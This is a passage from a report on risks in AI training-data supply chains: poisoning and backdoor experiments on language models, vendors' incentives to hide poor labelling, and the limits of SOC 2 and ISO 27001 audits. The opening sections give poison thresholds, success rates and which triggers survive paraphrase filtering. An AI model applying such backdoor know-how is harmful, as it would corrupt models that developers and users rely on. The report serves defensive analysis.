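Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. The only commercial model the researchers trained was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years old. They added the poison after OpenAI had finished its own training, so they did not test whether poison would survive that training.

Larger models may be easier to poison in some ways. With 200 poisoned shop examples, Boisvert and colleagues' attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 per cent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Sanderson's smallest model was also the one that resisted the attack through a reward model. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, whether poisoned or good. But the models compared were much smaller than the largest commercial ones,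 and the comparisons don't show what happens when a larger model also gets much more safety training.

The backdoors were also simple. In its summary of the study by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned samples holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Producing gibberish after a trigger requires no judgement about when an attack would be useful. The agents that leaked data were closer to a realistic threat, but they had only one harmful action to learn.

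Most of the training data was public, and the researchers usually trained on it without the filters and human reviews that a developer would use. They also generally knew how much poison would reach the model, which a real attacker would not know. In the shop experiment, the attack's success rate rose from 1 per cent with 80 poisoned examples to 97 per cent with 100, so a filter that removed even a fifth of the poison could sometimes make a large difference.

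Not every kind of processing helps, though. Wu and colleagues used another model to paraphrase poisoned benchmark questions, as a developer might, and then removed any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoors still worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing erased triggers made of odd words or invisible characters but preserved those that were part of a question's subject or format.

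Production training also has more stages than these experiments. Additional clean rounds could suppress a backdoor, as they did for Sanderson and colleagues, but regular deliveries of data from the same vendor would give an attacker more chances to revive it. None of the experiments followed poisoned data through a frontier developer's full pipeline, including its filters and repeated safety training. They therefore don't establish 250 documents or 1.5 per cent of preference pairs as a threshold for a commercial model, or show that staying below either number is safe.

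Souly and colleagues say that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of attacks through the web. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for most attackers is getting chosen material into the training set, rather than producing enough of it. A compromised vendor already has a way to deliver that material, although it must still get past the developer's filters.

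## Why might a vendor hide quality failures from its client?

If a subcontractor spoiled its 1,500 preference pairs, the vendor would probably find out before the developer did. Whether it would tell the developer depends partly on how much it would lose by doing so. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal can't fully observe. Here the developer is the principal and the vendor is the agent, but the vendor has the same problem with its subcontractor, and the subcontractor with its annotators.

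### What the client can't observe

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström analysed hidden effort, where a client sees the result of the work but not how hard anyone tried. Luck also affects results, so a worker whose pay depends on them will want compensation for the risk. Holmström showed that the client can write a better contract by using any further signal that reveals something about effort. In labelling, low agreement between annotators could mean that they were careless or that the prompts were hard. Records of how long each item took and who reviewed it would help the client tell which, but the vendor often holds them.

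Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how little a client can learn by checking preference data. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. An expert then labels some of the same items. The chance that the two agree on an item is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c is larger when the better answer is more obvious to both of them. Suppose every pair is a fairly close call, in which any careful person has a 70 per cent chance of preferring the first answer. Then c is only 0.16. An annotator who is careful with 95 per cent of the items will agree with the expert 57.6 per cent of the time, and one who is careful with 80 per cent will agree 56.4 per cent of the time.

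Detecting such a small difference takes many checks. For three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items to assess one annotator reasonably well. If the annotator rates 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly assessment could mean checking several hundred of them. A company with enough experts to do that could have them do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess them.

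Before signing a contract, a vendor may also know things about its workforce that the client does not. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European annotator accounts, where one advertisement showed a screenshot from Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. A vendor that suspects many of its accounts are rented can still quote for a project that requires European annotators. If developers can't tell this vendor from a more careful one, the careful vendor has to compete with a rival whose costs are lower.

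Paying for results can make matters worse, as Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991. When a client can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest, so a flat fee sometimes works better. If a developer pays for the number of items and a high rate of agreement, the vendor gains little by spending an extra hour on a difficult item or checking whether account holders do their own work. Security is an extreme case, because closing old accounts costs money and doesn't improve any quality score.

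Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) showed that a supervisor the client relies on to watch workers may collude with them. In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt a worker, and can hide it but can't invent it. The worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the client must make reporting the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe, which makes honest supervision expensive. A reviewer at a labelling firm has a reason to hide bad work even without a bribe, because rejecting a fifth of a team's work may make the reviewer's own employer miss its deadline.

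### When hiding pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives could work out. Suppose a vendor can save $200,000 by skipping a review that its contract requires. If the developer finds out, the vendor loses a contract worth $1.5 million in future profit. Cheating pays if

saving > chance of detection × loss

At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is $150,000, so the vendor comes out $50,000 ahead. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $300,000 and cheating no longer pays. The break-even point is about 13 per cent.

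That break-even point depends heavily on what the vendor has to lose. If the $1.5 million were revenue, and only a fifth of it was profit, cheating would pay unless the chance of detection was above 67 per cent. The vendor also has less to lose if the developer might leave anyway. A 40 per cent chance of that reduces the expected future profit at stake to $900,000. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, cheating would then save the vendor $200,000 at an expected loss of $180,000.

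Repeated deliveries give the developer more chances to notice the missing review. If it had a separate 10 per cent chance with each of six weekly batches, it would have a 47 per cent chance of noticing at some point, and the vendor's expected loss would rise to about $700,000. In practice, a check that misses the problem in the first batch will probably miss it in the second as well, so both figures would be lower.

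Once a bad batch has gone out, the vendor has to decide whether to confess. Suppose that redoing the batch costs $100,000 and the developer has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault by itself. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $300,000. The cost of confessing depends on how the developer is likely to react:

| Chance that the developer cancels after a confession | Expected cost of confessing | Cheaper choice |
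|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | Confess |
| 10% | $250,000 | Confess |
| 50% | $850,000 | Keep quiet |

If the contract were much larger, the cost of redoing the work would hardly matter. The vendor would mainly consider whether admitting the failures or hiding them was more likely to make the client leave.

The developer's chances are worse if the bad news starts lower down. Suppose an annotator reports a problem that has to pass through three tiers, and each passes it on with a probability of 0.8. The chance that the developer hears of it is

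0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about half. To raise this to 90 per cent, each tier would have to pass on about 97 per cent of problems. A direct line from annotators to the developer would also help. If annotators used it for 30 per cent of problems, independently of the other route, the developer would hear of about two-thirds.

These probabilities are also illustrative, and real firms don't decide independently. For example, a subcontractor that knows its vendor dislikes bad news will probably report less of it.

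### Spam and chatbot answers

In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, specialists were supposed to do the work, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with material described in the documents as spam, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning.

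Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some of those Scale AI caught disguised their location and came back. A former manager at Remotasks, Scale AI's crowdwork platform, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked that contributors had them. The manager also recalled a time when the team that assigned contributors sent over 800 spammers at once. Some memos called for removing or refusing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt and Kenya. This would have excluded honest annotators there, but not spammers who disguised their location.

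Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

Both accounts could be largely true, since the former contractors described what people submitted and Scale AI described what it delivered. Without a sample of the delivered data, outsiders can't tell how much spam reached Google. The reporting also doesn't establish that Scale AI hid the problem from Google. But a client that had paid for specialists would want to know that nobody was checking the workers' degrees, even if the filter caught all the spam.

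Chatbots make poor work harder to recognise. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that firms had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Reviewers were told not to use AI detectors, which are unreliable, but to judge the overall pattern. They looked for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, and were not to tell annotators what had given them away. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes experts immediately once it confirms that they used AI for a task.

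The dismissals show that vendors look for AI-written answers and act on what they find, but they don't show what share the vendors catch. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news article, summarises a New Scientist investigation that found many paid AI trainers using chatbots against company rules.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a study in which 34 per cent of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. The paper also reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience,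 so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Six of the 44 researchers who noticed AI-written answers had kept at least some of those answers in their data unmarked. They had no client to lose, so they may have done this out of uncertainty or convenience more than a wish to hide anything. These figures may not apply to vendors, which often monitor annotators more closely and pay them better than academic studies do.

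An article excerpt reposted by a forum user called Infrapink describes a case resembling Tirole's model, although a repost is weak evidence. A worker at Outlier had secretly used AI for training tasks and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. Management wavered between tolerating the practice and banning it. A supervisor with that history would know what to look for but might be reluctant to report people for it.

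### A few very large clients

Many vendors depend on very few customers. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. When Appen lost Google, which had provided about 30 per cent of its revenue, it had to cut costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees. Scale AI reportedly earned $150 million, or about 20 per cent of its revenue, from Google before Google left in 2025. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Mercor earned about 91 per cent of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

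This dependence means a vendor loses more when a client leaves, whether the vendor confesses a failure or is caught hiding one. That gives it more reason not to cheat, but can also make it less willing to admit cheating afterwards. A vendor can also lose a client despite doing good work. Google said it ended its contract with Appen to improve efficiency, and it reportedly left Scale AI because of Meta's investment in the company. A vendor that expects to lose a contract for such reasons has less to gain from careful work.

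Silva also reports that TELUS named the possible loss of large contracts as a business risk and warned that it could lead clients to demand lower prices. If the price falls and the deadline stays the same, review is one of the easier things to cut.

Vendors also have good commercial reasons to be honest. The large developers use several vendors, so they can compare batches and move work away from a bad supplier. A vendor that hopes to sell to the same few companies for years can't disappoint many of them without losing much of its market. Mercor lost Meta after its breach but kept other leading customers, which suggests that admitting a failure needn't be ruinous. However, hackers had already announced that theft, so Mercor could not have kept it secret.

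Developers also measure quality themselves, as NVIDIA did by comparing several ratings of each pair. A developer that samples deliveries can raise the chance of detection well above the 13 per cent in the example. These pressures should work best for obvious faults, such as code that doesn't run. They are weaker when the fault is a slightly worse judgement on a hard question, or when confidentiality agreements stop clients from telling each other about problems with a vendor.

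### Paying for better work

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses one possible remedy, a bonus for annotators who do well enough on hidden test questions. As the company adds test questions, the score becomes a more accurate measure of effort. Annotators can then safely reduce their effort towards the level needed to pass, because doing better earns nothing extra. The company therefore has to set the pass mark close to the quality it wants.

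Pay that rises steadily with the score avoids this cliff. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares both schemes with an ideal contract, under which the company could observe quality perfectly. With n checked items, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to

- 1 / √(n log n) with a single bonus
- 1 / n with steadily rising pay

For a large audit, quadrupling the number of checks would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its original size with rising pay, but only to a little under half with a single bonus.

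Either scheme fails if the people being assessed can recognise the test questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of test question in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some openly told people to choose a particular answer, while others looked like ordinary pairs but had one clearly better answer. Success on the ordinary-looking questions better predicted accuracy on the rest of the work. Such questions can therefore help to identify good annotators, but the experiment did not test whether bonuses improve a vendor's work. An annotator could also take care over the obvious pairs and guess on the difficult ones, where human judgement is most valuable.

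*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes checking annotators by giving them some items twice and comparing their answers. If careful annotators contradict themselves 5 per cent of the time, someone who is careful with 95 per cent of items would agree with their own earlier answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for someone who is careful with 80 per cent. This gap is much larger than in the expert check on close calls. But an annotator who always chose the longer answer, or always favoured the same political party, would get a perfect score.

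Both papers model a company that pays individual annotators. A vendor has more ways to game a bonus than an individual annotator does, because it can assign its best people to the items it expects the client to audit. To prevent this, the client would have to choose the items to audit itself, after delivery, and might need audit rights to examine the records behind them.

A developer could also promise not to penalise a vendor for reporting a fault early. In the earlier example, this would cut the cost of confessing from $850,000 to $100,000 for a vendor that expected a 50 per cent chance of cancellation. The vendor could abuse the promise by skipping the $200,000 review and confessing just before the developer's own check, since redoing the batch would cost only $100,000. The promise should therefore exclude deliberate breaches of the contract and faults reported after an audit has begun.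 A vendor might also report dozens of trivial faults to make a serious one less noticeable.

Annotators would need the same protection. Business Insider (2026) reported that Handshake, another data vendor, refused to pay contractors for some of their work after accusing them of breaking platform rules. Handshake told one contractor that the decision was final and could not be appealed. A vendor may reasonably refuse to pay for fabricated work, but an annotator who expects to lose the money has good reason not to admit using a chatbot. Still, nine of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said that workers had volunteered that they used AI.

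Longer contracts can help by giving the vendor more future income to protect. But if the developer can't end the contract early for poor quality, the vendor risks little until renewal. It could also do its best work just before the renewal decision and less careful work afterwards. If neither side expects to renew, the vendor has even less reason to do the last few batches well, so the developer could hold back part of the payment until it has tested them. Even then, a small subcontractor might close and reopen under another name, leaving its poor reputation behind.

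No public study seems to have tested penalty-free disclosure or longer contracts at a data vendor. The case for them rests on reasoning about incentives, and a developer would have to try them to learn how vendors respond.

### Sabotage that looks like poor work

One contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That is probably right for general sabotage, but less so for ratings slanted on one subject.

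A vendor that sees only a low score can't easily tell a saboteur from somebody who is tired or copying from a chatbot. It may remove the person, redo the rejected items and deliver the batch on time. That may be enough if the person was careless, but if it was sabotage, the developer would also want to recheck all the person's other work and look for the same pattern in other accounts. If the vendor routinely hides poor work from the developer, its staff could hide sabotage without knowing it.

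Better payment terms would do little to deter a saboteur, but they could help if they made the vendor more willing to investigate and report poor work.

A developer that learned of sabotage would also have little to gain by publicising it. An announcement would raise doubts about its own model and might reveal what data it buys and from whom, and the vendor could lose other customers. The two companies would probably prefer to replace the data and settle privately, which would leave the subcontractor's other customers without a warning.

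## Do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and security questionnaires protect the labels?

A developer that can't count on its vendor to admit problems can ask for outside assurance. Many data vendors advertise a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and large customers often send a security questionnaire. An accountant does the SOC 2 examination and a certification body does the ISO 27001 audit, but the vendor fills in the questionnaire itself. The vendor also usually chooses and pays the outside examiner, and has a large say in what the examiner looks at.

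### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a firm's controls, the measures that protect its systems and data. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), an accountancy body, sets the criteria. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) that SOC 2 is not a certification, although vendors often call it one. Only a licensed accountant may sign the report, which offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. But SOC 2 reports on two firms may cover quite different things.

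The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria, 33 of them in security, the only compulsory category. A firm adds other categories depending on what it has promised its customers. A report on the British IT company ANS (2023), for example, covers only security.

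Within each category, the firm designs its own controls and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. The AICPA's "points of focus" suggest what to consider, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that controls don't have to address every one. One vendor might promise to close an annotator's account within a day of the person leaving and another within a month, and both could get a clean report.

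There are two types of report. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls at one moment, and a Type II report assesses how they worked over a period, according to the accountancy firm Baker Tilly. A vendor could get a Type I report the week after it wrote its rule on closing accounts, before anybody had left. For a Type II report, the auditor would check a sample of leavers. Suppose the vendor had failed to close 4 per cent of their accounts and the auditor looked at 25. The chance of picking none of the open ones is

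0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36

so the auditor would miss the problem more than a third of the time. At a vendor that loses 5,000 annotators a year, 4 per cent is 200 working logins.

The vendor's management writes the system description that the auditor examines. Management could describe the labelling platform and leave out the shared documents and chat channels where project managers explain the work. The auditor should object to a misleading description, but a narrow one is not necessarily misleading. Scale AI's publicly accessible instructions were in Google Docs, which a description of the platform alone might not have covered.

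Subcontractors can also fall outside the examination. Management may choose between two methods, according to a table published by the US Department of Labor (2022). The auditor tests the subcontractor's controls along with the firm's own under the inclusive method, but leaves out the subcontractor's controls under the carve-out method. The audit firm Schellman says a carve-out report must still disclose that the subcontractor exists, and Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* adds that the auditor must still judge how the examined firm monitors it.

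If a data vendor carved a labelling centre in Nairobi out of its audit, the auditor might confirm that someone at the vendor reads the centre's security reports each year, but nobody would have to test whether former staff can still log in there. The disclosure rule applies only to subcontractors whose controls the vendor relies on to keep its promises, so a small firm that only recruits annotators might not be disclosed.

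The AICPA's cybersecurity risk management examination would suit a worried developer better than SOC 2. In that examination, management is responsible for every control in the programme, even those that a third party operates, and has to describe them all. But customers have settled on SOC 2, which Pawlicki calls the "gold standard" for outsourced services.

### Processing integrity and honest labels

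Of the four optional categories, processing integrity sounds the most relevant to labelling. One of its criteria requires a firm to deliver complete, accurate and timely output that meets its specifications, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*. The points of focus include protecting stored output from corruption and keeping records of what the system produced.

For a data vendor, the output would be the delivery file. An auditor could check that every approved item reaches the file and that the ratings match those in the database. This would help catch lost records and swapped columns, and perhaps an engineer who rewrote ratings during export. Linford & Co's *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?* lists a separate requirement, from an older version of the criteria, that somebody authorise any change to data outside routine processing. An administrator editing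 approved labels fits that description almost exactly. The current version has five processing integrity criteria instead of six and no longer includes this one.

None of this covers the annotator's judgement. If an annotator deliberately prefers the worse answer and the platform records that choice faithfully, the processing was still accurate. Digital Forensics' *SOC 2 Type II Certified Certifications* similarly warns that processing integrity does not necessarily imply data integrity.

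A developer could narrow this gap by requiring in the specification that three people rate each item independently and that no two of them share a manager. The auditor could then test whether those requirements were met, although three dishonest people with different managers would still pass.

The same category can apply to the developer's own systems. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends that firms building AI use only approved and authorised training datasets. That would keep out a file from an unknown source but not a poisoned file from an approved vendor.

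### ISO 27001 and the vendor's chosen scope

ISO 27001 covers a firm's management system, which is how it identifies security risks, decides what to do about each one, checks whether its measures work and corrects those that don't. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between.

ISO 27001 requires a firm to consider loss of integrity as well as theft, so a vendor whose certificate covers its labelling work should have considered the risk that somebody alters the labels. The vendor may then decide that the risk is small enough to accept. One of its own managers makes that decision, although the developer would suffer most of the damage.

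The firm also declares the scope of its system. A vendor could certify its American headquarters and its software while leaving out the offices where annotators work. The omission is easy to spot on the certificate, which states the scope, but not from a logo on a website.

A second document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the firm has chosen and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's Annex A. Customers who see only the certificate won't know what it contains. Four of the Annex A controls deal with suppliers:

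- **5.19** asks the firm to manage the security risks that come from using suppliers.
- **5.20** asks it to agree security requirements with each supplier.
- **5.21** asks it to manage risks in the supply chain for information technology, including software such as LiteLLM.
- **5.22** asks it to monitor suppliers' security and manage changes in their services.

These controls can bring a labelling subcontractor into the audit even when its offices are out of scope. Before 2024, Humans in the Loop had written rules for its subcontractors but no reliable way to check that they were followed, which would probably fall short of control 5.22. An auditor would want evidence that the vendor checks its subcontractors, but would rarely visit them to repeat the checks. The auditor is even further removed from a subcontractor's own suppliers, which the vendor may know about only from the subcontractor.

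The ISO certificate also gives a customer less information than a SOC 2 Type II report. The certificate shows that the firm passed, while the report lists the auditor's tests and any control that failed, so a developer may learn more from the report even when it includes failures.

### Questionnaires

Developers use security questionnaires to ask vendors about practices such as encryption, staff training and access reviews, but usually send them only to tier 1. The questionnaires can cover subcontractors, but the tier 1 vendor answers those questions too, and Humans in the Loop has shown how little a well-meaning vendor may know about its second tier.

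DeepDelver is an anonymous group of people whose employers bought compliance software from a start-up called Delve. In *Delve* (2026), the group describes one of these companies, where the software automatically answered about 70 per cent of a customer's security questionnaire using policies the company had adopted without rewriting. The company noticed that the answers included a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, that had never taken place, but it kept quiet.

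Quite a few large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report. Stricter customers sent questionnaires, and might then ask for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The company could not honestly supply these documents, and it lost several deals during security reviews. This is one anonymous account from people who admit misleading their customers, but it suggests that requesting documents is far more effective than asking questions alone.

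Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 vendors close old accounts promptly and all 70 say so. If 20 of the other 30 also say so, a "yes" is true 78 per cent of the time (70 out of 90), only slightly better than the 70 per cent the developer could assume without asking. If the developer also demands the last three months of records, which all 70 honest vendors can supply but only three of the 20 dishonest ones can fake, a "yes" backed by records is true 96 per cent of the time (70 out of 73).

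Most of the questions in a general questionnaire are also about theft and downtime. To learn how the labels are protected, a developer would have to add questions, such as who can change a rating after review and whether the system keeps the old value.

### Five ways the labels could go wrong

The table assumes that the vendor has an honest SOC 2 Type II report that covers only security, and an ISO 27001 certificate that covers its labelling platform. Neither guarantees that a problem will be prevented, so "yes" means that the vendor needs measures against it and that an auditor should look for them.

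| Case | Must it try to prevent this? | Must it try to detect this? | Must it report this to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses stolen platform credentials | Yes, by limiting access and checking logins | Yes, by logging and monitoring activity | It needs an incident procedure, but the deadline and the duty to tell clients depend mostly on contract and law |
| An insider edits finished labels | Partly, by limiting administrators' powers | Partly; it must log their activity, but need not compare labels with earlier versions | Only if somebody recognises the edit as an incident |
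| A subcontractor uses undeclared workers | Partly, through its rules for suppliers | Partly, through supplier reviews that may consist of paperwork | No general duty |
| Annotators paste in AI answers | Only as a leak of the client's text to an outside tool | Only as a leak, and with difficulty on home computers | Possibly as a leak, but not as bad labels |
| Annotators coordinate a slant | No | No | No |

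A questionnaire creates none of these duties. It might reveal the first three cases if the vendor knows the answer and gives it truthfully.

Adding processing integrity to the scope of a SOC 2 audit would mainly help against an insider who alters finished labels, because the auditor could then test whether labels stay as the reviewers left them. It would do little about annotators who submit AI-generated answers unless the labelling specification banned them, and nothing about annotators who give their labels the same slant, whether sincerely or dishonestly.

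The certificates do help with the first two cases. Several of the known lapses at data vendors were failures of ordinary access control, which a competent auditor would ask about. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022, including cutting off access immediately when a remote worker leaves and separating duties so that nobody approves or tests their own changes to a system. An attacker who can't use a former annotator's login or push through a change alone needs an accomplice or a more sophisticated method.

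Good logs also help after a break-in. Mercor has not said publicly whether its intruder changed anything. A vendor that records every edit, with the old and new values, could answer that question quickly. The standards call for logging but let the vendor decide how much detail to keep. Many auditors would accept a log that shows only that an administrator opened the database, but a developer could not use it to check whether any labels had changed.

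A SOC 2 report may reveal some incidents, but slowly. Fitzgerald writes that the AICPA's guidance covers when a firm should disclose a significant incident in its system description. Firms usually commission these reports once a year, so a developer that relied on them could train a model on the data in March and only later learn of an intrusion that had happened in January.

### The Delve affair

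All of this assumes that someone actually carried out the audit. Delve sold compliance software and promised that it would get companies through SOC 2 and ISO 27001 in days. In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver published an analysis of the leaked files in March 2026.

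The files comprised 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 reports for particular sentences and found the same line about security software in 493 and the same grammatical mistake in 492. Press accounts therefore call the reports near-identical, but the matching sentences show only that the reports shared a template. More strikingly, all 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer during the period. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

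DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and invented evidence such as board meeting minutes, and that the auditors signed without testing anything.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that their reports were valid and that human error had exposed a document with links to drafts. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the final opinions, and that what DeepDelver calls pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. In April the founders called the allegations "a targeted cyberattack" and accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and cherry-picking screenshots, according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026).

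Small software companies often use the same cloud services and buy the same policies, so templates could explain the repeated sentences in their system descriptions. Identical test results at 259 companies are harder to explain that way. But the leaked files include drafts, which can't show what an auditor did before signing the final version. The auditors' working papers would settle that, but they aren't public.

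Several organisations acted before any ruling. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which one of the founders described as parting ways. LiteLLM, which had obtained its security certificates through Delve, broke with the company after the March attack. A better audit might not have stopped that attack, which probably came through another company's security scanner. According to a news story reposted by Infinity Compliance, Delve said it would stay in business and offered all its customers free re-audits and penetration tests from April. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed.

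Official action has been limited. In an undated notice in *System and Organization Controls*, still online in early December 2026, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and says it refers cases to state boards of accountancy. The notice contains no findings, and no court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the allegations.

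### How the accountants police SOC 2

Accountants had complained about cheap SOC 2 work before DeepDelver published. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group described software companies that promise a report within weeks or even hours and send clients to networks of small audit firms. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a firm could be identical except for the client's logo. The software companies replied that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to get. The working group members agreed that the tools save time, for example by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. They objected mainly to the pressure on auditors to skip the thinking.

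The AICPA has since warned auditors that an arrangement with a tool provider can threaten their independence if it limits their ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies (*SOC Engagements*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

The main check on the auditors is peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. Enrolled firms undergo it every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports new advice for reviewers, who often need to look at more than one SOC 2 file. If something seems wrong, they may compare about five from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would mean that the work broke professional standards. The firm might then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished work. AICPA staff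 planned to start contacting review teams in June, before the teams inspect firms that do SOC 2 work.

This should catch careless firms that belong to the programme, but it comes long after customers have relied on the reports. A firm that passed last month may not face another review for almost three years. The programme does not cover people who sign reports without a licence, who are a matter for the states. Pawlicki maintains that most firms do the work properly.

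A developer can look up the auditor's licence and ask for the auditor's latest peer review result, which the Journal also advises companies to do before hiring one. It can also read the SOC 2 report for signs that someone visited the vendor. If the report hardly mentions annotators or subcontractors, it probably came from a template or defines the system too narrowly to cover most of the risk.

### Do certified firms suffer fewer breaches?

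There seems to be no public research on whether certified data vendors have fewer breaches, or whether vendors' questionnaire answers predict how secure they are. LiteLLM held certificates and hackers compromised it twice in a year, but it got those certificates through Delve, so the case is weak evidence about certificates obtained honestly.

Comparing the number of breaches at certified and uncertified firms would be misleading. Firms tend to get certificates once they have large customers, and by then they have more worth stealing. Suppose a certificate halves the chance that an attack succeeds, but certified firms face three times as many attacks. They would then have one and a half times as many breaches as uncertified firms, despite being better protected. Certified firms may also have better logs, and so discover intrusions that others miss. A fairer study would follow similar firms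 before and after certification.

For tampering, even that study would have no known cases to count. The argument for certificates there depends on the controls themselves.

### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI and requires a certified firm to run a management system for the AI it develops, provides or uses. The standard's annex includes controls on acquiring data, checking its quality and recording where it came from. These controls are more relevant to labelling than anything in ISO 27001, but the firm again chooses the scope and decides how much detail is enough. A developer might record that a batch came from a named vendor on a certain date and consider the provenance documented, without knowing who wrote any of the items.

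The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for machine learning, comes closest to covering the labels themselves. Part 2 defines measures such as accuracy, consistency and balance, Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 gives guidance on the process, including how to organise labelling. A vendor that followed the series would probably produce fewer careless labels and might notice that one subcontractor's ratings differ from everyone else's.

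Such measures are much weaker against a deliberate attack. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, the 90 poisoned refusals that produced a backdoor made up less than 0.4 per cent of the fine-tuning set. A perfect inspection would still have rated the set more than 99.6 per cent accurate, which would satisfy any buyer. Slanted labels can also score well on consistency, because the annotators agree with one another.

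In October 2026 the AICPA also announced an AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, so a firm that sells human judgements is not an obvious candidate.

A proposed revision of SOC 2 may matter more, since so many vendors already have a report. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds points of focus on data poisoning and the management of training data. Fitzgerald notes another point of focus on evaluating outside components, including software, AI models and the interfaces that connect them. This would give an auditor a clear reason to ask a vendor about a library like LiteLLM. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description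 Criteria*, reports that the AICPA also wants to change the rules for management's description of the system.

Points of focus would remain optional, and the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI. A data vendor might also read "data poisoning" as a danger to the AI tools it uses and overlook the labels it sells. Developers could raise this with the AICPA, which is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Unless a vendor adopts them early, its clients probably won't see a Type II report under the new criteria until well into 2028.

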